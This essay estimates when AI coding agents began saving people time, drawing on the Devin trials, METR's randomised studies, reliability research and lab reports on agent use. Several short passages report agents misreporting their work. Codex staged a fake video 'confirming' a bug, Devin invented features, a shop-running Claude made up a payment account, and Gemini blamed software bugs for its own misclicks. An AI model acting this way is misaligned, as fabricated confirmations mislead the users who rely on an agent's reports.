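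Two other assumptions may make delegation look worse than it is, because they ignore that a failed attempt can leave something useful and that a user may learn which tasks an agent can handle. GPT-4 could complete roughly one in ten one-hour tasks. Delegating all of them would have lost time, but a user who knew in advance which ones it could complete would have delegated only those and saved 50 minutes on each.

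### Mid-2024: new apps and the Devin trials

The case for mid-2024 rests largely on products such as the app builder Bolt.new, which became possible with that summer's models. Understanding AI lists similar products, including Lovable and Replit, that let people with little or no programming experience create an app from one prompt. It dates the first systems that consistently completed complex, multi-step work to the second half of 2024. Anthropic claims that its Sonnet models have been developers' favourites worldwide since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, though it gives no figures.

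Agents likely crossed the threshold early in app builders. For a customer who cannot program, *H* is the time it takes to learn, or to earn enough to hire a programmer, so even an agent that often fails can be worth using. The customer also has no existing code for the agent to damage.

Professional programmers had a much worse experience with Devin. The company Cognition presented this agent in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer and made it generally available that December. Users gave it jobs in the chat program Slack, and it worked on them in its own computing environment with a browser, code editor and command line.

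*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports that Devin succeeded at 3 of the 20 tasks tried by a team at the research company Answer.AI and failed at 14, with 3 inconclusive. One success was copying data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet, which took an hour of Devin's time and a few minutes of its user's. But when a user asked it to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service did not support, Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that did not exist.

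At a success rate of 15%, delegating a one-hour task saves only nine minutes on average, so spending ten minutes on instructing and checking would already be a net loss. The testers often spent far longer than that because they kept trying to rescue failed attempts. One spent several hours on a feature with Devin before writing it alone in about 90 minutes. The team also could not find any pattern in which tasks would work, so it couldn't save time by delegating selectively. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were small enough to do faster by hand, and that it would probably fail at the larger ones that might have saved time.

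An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI got similar results from ten tasks on a chat application. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports that Devin completed one task fully and one partly, at a cost of $212. The task it fully completed was the simplest, creating a stand-in for a database for the company's tests. On the other eight, Devin either produced no working change or produced one that did not solve the problem, even after several rounds of corrections.

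A Stanford researcher who subscribed to Devin for a month was struck by the contrast between its performance and progress on benchmarks. *Hands-on Experience with Devin* (2025) reports that the best score on a smaller version of SWE-bench rose from 0.33% in October 2023 to 55% at the start of 2025. The researcher traces many of Devin's failures to poor communication with the user and poor awareness of its own situation, which a benchmark with fixed instructions is unlikely to reveal. Even so, Devin was the only agent, apart from the researcher's own, that had proved usable over several sessions.

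All three trials were small, and the testers chose the tasks. The trials also took place after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so good models were evidently not enough to make unsupervised work on existing code worthwhile. Husain and colleagues did better with Cursor, a code editor in which the programmer directs the model step by step. Mid-2024 is therefore a plausible date for the threshold for new apps and closely supervised help, but early for agents that work alone.

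### February 2025: Claude Code and Pokémon

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with a limited preview of Claude Code, a coding agent that programmers run from the command line. The agent could search and edit a project's files, write and run tests, and send finished changes to GitHub. Willison (2025) attributed its power to its ability to both edit code and run tests.

Anthropic said its own staff already found Claude Code indispensable, especially for debugging, large reorganisations of code, and test-driven development, in which the programmer writes the tests before the code. In early testing, the tool completed in one pass some tasks that would normally take at least 45 minutes by hand. A task of that length is worth delegating in the first two columns of the table above. But Anthropic was announcing a product and did not say how many attempts failed. It also promised more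 reliable tool calls and support for long-running commands, both of which matter for unattended work.

The Liquid AI engineer had changed course by April 2025. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) explains that the company kept its subscription because the engineer had learned to expect Devin to do 30–50% of a task instead of all of it. If an agent reliably does a share *w* of a task that takes a person *H* minutes, delegating saves *wH* − *k* minutes, where *k* is the time the person spends on delegating. An agent that reliably does 40% of a one-hour task therefore saves time if *k* is under 24 minutes. The engineer also had two or three copies of Devin try different designs for the same feature, then picked one to pursue.

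The engineer compared Devin to three to five interns per engineer, and thought five was about the limit because a person still had to finish their work. Devin was still poor at some routine jobs, such as upgrading a common code-checking tool. The engineer credits better habits for the change in opinion and does not mention a better model. This is therefore evidence that users can lower their own threshold, but only weak evidence for a jump in February.

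Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run at *Pokémon Red*, in which it beat three bosses, tested its persistence. Anthropic gave the model the screen image, a basic memory, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around, so that it could keep playing after its context window filled up. David Hershey, who ran the project at Anthropic, had also tried the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he told Engadget that 3.7 was the first version in which "you could squint and see signs of life". It spent less time stuck on false assumptions, though it could still make a guess and act on it for hours.

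The public could watch this on a livestream. In one run, Claude took 78 hours to get through a cave and ended up stuck in a city because it never talked to the character who could help it progress. It often wrote a wrong conclusion in its notes and later relied on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody would have delegated a job to an agent that worked like this.

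### The METR trial

The best field evidence from early 2025 is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the programmers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards.

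Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Of the 246 completed tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. When programmers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, splitting work into smaller pieces or producing longer code with AI could not make them look more productive.

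The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked experts in economics, who predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning, who predicted 38%.

Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code.

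The break-even formula suggests why familiarity matters. The average task in the trial took about two hours. If outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, as they did on a few of METR's own jobs, that task would take an outsider 10 to 36 hours. On METR's curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed at about 15% of 10-hour tasks and 6% of 36-hour tasks. Multiplying those rates by the maintainer's two hours gives a *pH* of only 7 to 17 minutes, and writing careful instructions and reviewing the result could easily take that long. The estimate is crude, and the programmers could also use AI for just part of a task, but it shows that a model with a one-hour horizon could still slow them down.

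The study had only 16 programmers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and METR gives a range from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved a lot of time. In a preliminary test on some of the same projects, unsupervised agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

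The experienced programmers in the trial believed they were 20% faster when they were actually slower, so an engineer's liking for Devin or Anthropic's enthusiasm for Claude Code is poor evidence of time saved. The trial is also strong evidence against a general threshold in February 2025, at least for experts working on mature code.

### Late 2025

BLOG@CACM's *Claude 4's Agency in Practice* describes a direct comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the models that replaced it in May 2025. Jenil Shah, a software engineering manager, asked three models for a plugin that would send tasks from a to-do list program to OpenAI's models for analysis. Claude Opus 4 produced a working plugin after two follow-up prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not produced one after more than ten rounds of corrections. Each correction adds to *k*, so Opus 4 needed much less supervision, although this is one task and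 one tester.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The effect could be anything from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers, and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so neither estimate rules out no effect.

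METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because AI had become too popular for the study's design to work. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to work without AI. Programmers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting, found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

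Programmers' refusal to work without AI is a sign that something had changed, but the first trial showed that they can misjudge how much AI helps them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's data to check whether programmers could at least predict which tasks AI would help with. Tasks went 6% faster with AI overall and 12% faster where programmers had expected it to save substantial time. Their predictions seem to be somewhat informative, which would mean that AI would have helped more with the missing tasks than with the average task. In a short summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the data suggest a "material acceleration", but in its longer account it calls them only very weak evidence of how large the acceleration is.

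The programmer Dan Luu has used AI heavily since November 2025. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a system that turns customers' complaints into proposed fixes. People at the company review every fix, and so far none is known to have addressed a nonexistent bug.

By 2026, some claims were much larger. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Even a much smaller gain would put Anthropic's programmers well past break-even.

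### The missing agent

*GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent*, published in the newsletter Second Thoughts in August 2025, argued that real agents had hardly got any closer. It accepted that coding agents could handle moderately large jobs, but it used "real agent" to mean a system that pursues long-term goals independently in the real world, as AutoGPT was supposed to.

One of its examples is a small shop in Anthropic's office that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran for a month. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it set prices without finding out what the goods cost. After a staff member pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the employee discount, Claude announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

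Newer models did not do much better in AI Village, a project in which several agents work towards shared goals in public. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled for two weeks to open an online shop and blamed software bugs for problems caused mostly by its own misplaced clicks. When the goal was to complete as many games as possible in a week, GPT-5 spent its time on Minesweeper, which it never came close to winning, and on a scoresheet that it couldn't share with the other agents. Second Thoughts concluded that robust agents for the real world were still years away.

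Models overcame some of the obstacles sooner than that. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, though its harness had changed during the effort. Each model before it had got further or played more efficiently, but none had made a great leap. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the game, with a minimal harness that gave it only the screen. Earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with extra tools.

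Work with a robot dog showed similar progress. In August 2025, Anthropic staff who were not robotics experts tried to program one, and the team with help from Claude Opus 4.1 did much better than the team without it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) returned to the experiment the following June. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times as fast as the best human team had been with Opus 4.1's help, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026). The dog still failed to fetch the ball.

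These results weaken the article's case against persistence, since a model has to notice when it is stuck to finish a long game. They are less relevant to the shop. Players can see when they have made progress, and losing a battle carries no penalty, but a shopkeeper may not learn for weeks that a price was too low.

### One trend, many break-even points

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives evidence against a threshold in agents' ability. Its author had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might produce sudden leaps in 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. Time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer term, and the faster rate might reflect a one-time gain when OpenAI released o3.

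But a steady trend in ability is compatible with a threshold in usefulness, as the table of one-hour tasks shows. The more serious objection to a single date is that *H*, *k* and *p* all depend on the task and the person delegating it. Someone who can't program reached break-even on a simple app while the maintainer of a million-line project was still losing time. The results from Bolt.new, the Devin trials and METR's first experiment don't contradict each other, because they concern different thresholds.

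February 2025 is a better date for when a general-purpose coding agent became worth trying on ordinary, hour-long programming jobs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the first model in the table to save time by a comfortable margin when *k* is 20 minutes, and Claude Code put it in a harness that could run tests. For experts working on their own mature projects, late 2025 is more likely, but the evidence is weak because METR's second experiment lost the people and tasks that would have shown it most clearly.

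### Why code with tests came first

Programming with automatic tests was among the first kinds of work that agents could do usefully, and the formula helps explain why. Tests reduce *k* because they run in seconds, while reading a long change may take an hour. They also catch some failures that a tired reviewer would miss. They raise *p* because the agent can run them itself and try again. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, so a failure that somebody catches rarely wastes more than the time already spent.

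Tests also helped developers train the models, because software could score the attempts automatically. Poems and legal briefs are much harder to score this way, according to Understanding AI. Code was therefore easier to teach and check than a shop's pricing decisions.

Without good tests, an agent's work can look finished when it isn't. Answer.AI's testers asked Devin for a custom colour theme and got an example that looked fine, but when they tried to change the colours, they found that the theme did nothing. Later models had the same problem on a larger scale. A researcher at METR (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 build text versions of two card games, *Balatro* and *Slay the Spire*. Both were mostly playable, but months later a closer look at the *Slay the Spire* version revealed faults that only long play or an experienced player was likely to expose. The researcher's impression is that models'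 work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination, whereas first impressions of people's work are more informative.

A test is only useful if it tests the right thing. In mid-2025, Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change, said a test had confirmed it, and produced a video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had staged the video in an artificial browser set up to show the expected result.

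Luu kept using agents anyway, and is now comfortable releasing code they write without human review if the testing is thorough enough. This way of testing comes from Luu's former employer, a chip company where about a thousand computers ran tests day and night, most of them on new, randomly varied inputs. Agents make such testing much easier to set up, and often find serious bugs within minutes. But Luu finds them poor at deciding what to test unless a person directs them.

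## How dependable are agents on repeated runs and real work?

Luu can release code without reading it because thorough tests catch an agent's mistakes. Without such tests, users need to know whether an agent that did a job correctly today will do it correctly tomorrow, and they can't tell that from an average success rate.

### One success in five, or five out of five

Researchers measure this by running an agent on the same task several times. The measure pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

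pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

An agent with a 70% chance of success per run has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (1 − 0.3⁵), but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five (0.7⁵).

A real agent's runs are not independent in this way, because some tasks are harder for it than others. The table shows three imaginary agents with the same average.

| Agent | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
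|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% chance on half the tasks, 50% on the rest | 70% | 98% | 31% |
| Always solves 70% of tasks, never the others | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could solve many more long tasks at least some of the time than it could solve reliably. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model did much better on these tasks than she had expected. It solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time, but by her count it solved only four (21%) reliably.

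The lenient standard is appropriate when something can pick out the good attempt, as Anthropic's software tried to do on SWE-bench Verified, but the check has to be good. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others that day.

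The strict standard suits work where every attempt has consequences, such as customer service. It comes from TAU-bench, the 2024 benchmark on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled 81.2% of online shop cases and 58.4% of airline cases. If all cases were equally hard, those averages would give a pass^5 of 35% for the shop and 7% for the airline. The true figures are probably higher because cases differ in difficulty.

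A 2025 audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent could do the right thing on every run of such a task and still be marked as failing every time, so some of the apparent unreliability in early 2025 came from errors in the benchmark.

### Four aspects of reliability

The most thorough study of agent reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took four aspects of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as separate from average performance. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The researchers then defined twelve measures of the four aspects, each running from 0 to 1.

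| Aspect | Question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Variation in outcomes, actions and costs over five runs |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Success rate after rewording the task, changing data formats or making tools fail, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Match between the agent's stated confidence and its results |
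| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do |

The measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p̂* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

An agent's predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. Users need discrimination to decide which results to check, because an agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which results are more likely to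 be wrong.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes catastrophic harm on 1% of tasks and none on the rest would still get a high safety score of 0.99.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were the 165 public questions from GAIA and the 26 TAU-bench airline tasks that remained after the audit. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also wrote five rewordings of each task and, in a separate test, made tools fail 20% of the time.

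Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on TAU-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where the tasks are more varied. Agents often could not repeat a success. They tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.

More encouragingly, most of the models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Surprisingly, many had more trouble with reworded instructions than with broken tools, though the newest models handled rewording somewhat better. Calibration had clearly improved, above all in the Claude models. Discrimination had improved on TAU-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, and their most common violation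 was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

The way the study scores consistency may explain part of the flat trend. Suppose an old model fails a task on all five runs and a new one succeeds on three. The score for consistent outcomes falls from 1 to 0.04, although any user would prefer the new model. Models go through this stage of occasional success as they improve on hard tasks, so rapid progress can look like stagnation. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made their measures independent of ability, which is useful for diagnosis. But pass^*k* is better suited to a customer who wants the job done every time, because it counts only successes.

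The study also covers just two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random token sampling where possible, which probably makes the agents look better than they would in use, since developers often leave it on.

### Same tools, different inputs

A smaller study, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), looked at what changes from one run to the next. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were given 19 short office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted every task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

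Yagubyan compared the sequence of tools in each pair of runs by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches the contacts and sends an email, and another also checks the calendar in between, they differ by one change out of three and have a similarity of 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. The inputs to the tools overlapped less, averaging 0.69, and the final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time.

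Giving a tool different inputs on different runs did little harm, since a search for "alice" finds the same person as a search for "Alice". Runs that used different tools were less often correct. When a model's runs on a task had a tool similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when the similarity was lower. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, reduced the overlap in inputs from 0.72 to 0.52. This effect was larger than the differences between models, so Yagubyan advises developers to write clearer instructions before switching models.

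The link between steady tool use and success comes partly from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called all the required tools. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the runs that diverged did so within the first two calls, and recommends that developers monitor those calls. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so runs had little room to diverge later. In Lee's much longer tasks, successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart until near the end.

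### What a long horizon leaves out

METR's 80% time horizon also measures dependability, although it averages over many tasks and doesn't measure repeated success on one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for two models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the horizons below come from METR's original set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 min | 15 min |
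| o3 (April 2025) | 92 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 min | 25 min |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in six months, while the 80% horizon grew by two thirds. Reliability seems to have lagged behind ability, but the estimates are too noisy to be sure. METR has found very similar long-term trends at the 50% and 80% success rates and expects the same at higher rates.

By 2026 the estimated horizons were much longer and much less certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. If its 80% horizon were four to six times shorter, as METR found for earlier models, it would be two to three hours.

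These horizons apply to tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. For example, maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable change for about 40% of the tasks.

METR tried to cover more of this kind of work in its update of November 20, 2026, by adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities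 are still growing exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier horizons, close to the rate for 2025.

The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers did not consider any of the results clearly useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it works best when software can check the answer quickly, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

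The best models of late 2026 have the same difficulty with ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

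### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed published figures on how often agents complete work that people wanted done. An AI system judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them, and how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

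OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed in November. The Rundown AI gives its figures for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models.

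OpenAI's figures can be roughly compared with METR's by assuming that the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the first range and 5.7 hours in the second. METR's curve can then be fitted exactly to the two success rates for each month. For March, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes and the 80% horizon is 13 minutes. For October, the 50% horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes.

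On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, almost as fast as METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% result is shaky because it requires extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated during the year. Learning to avoid jobs that agents do badly would raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents, while handing over harder jobs of the same length would make the figures understate the improvement.

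### Do the forecasts overestimate agents?

Several influential forecasts extend METR's trend and predict that agents will soon complete very long tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) examines how these forecasts differ from the data from OpenAI and from similar data in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam's main comparison uses the 80% horizon. One way to estimate METR horizons for new models is to extrapolate from their scores on Epoch's index, which gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes). Comparing estimates for the same models reduces the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superhuman AI, overshoots by more than 110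 times for both companies. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than any of these forecasts implied.

Naam's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes that METR's curve gives for October, so the figure for OpenAI seems about right. It also fits the other evidence from real work. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even though agents have automated some components.

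But much of the gap could arise because the two kinds of horizon measure different things. METR's times are for people new to the code, while OpenAI's may be for its own researchers, who would need much less time for the same task. On a few of METR's own jobs, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the same ratio applies here, a 12-minute task for an insider would take an outsider between one hour and three and a half. That alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

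METR's tasks are also known to be possible and come with complete instructions. In real work, a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody can fix, or forget to mention a constraint that a colleague would have asked about. Such requests have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it has to succeed at all the others, and a slightly worse agent would have no 80% horizon, however long the tasks it could handle. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Such requests affect the 50% horizon much less, and at that level OpenAI's agents were improving at nearly the rate of METR's trend.

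The 26.7-hour figure is not a measurement either, and it is well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Naam's evidence is stronger against reading the time horizons as a description of real jobs than against METR's chart itself.

Another possible reply is that Anthropic's agents are much better than those of OpenAI or Google, but Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for this. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Because of that supervision, and because some of the ratings came from Claude, the figure does not show how often Claude succeeds alone.

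An agent that succeeds only 46% of the time can still be worth using, since delegating a three-hour task to it saves 83 minutes on average, before subtracting the time spent on instructions and checking. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer approves the result before it takes effect. They conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a good assistant but should not run unsupervised.

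OpenAI's researchers seem to use agents in this way. In October, each researcher kept the equivalent of 5.7 agents running for eight-hour days, on average. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".
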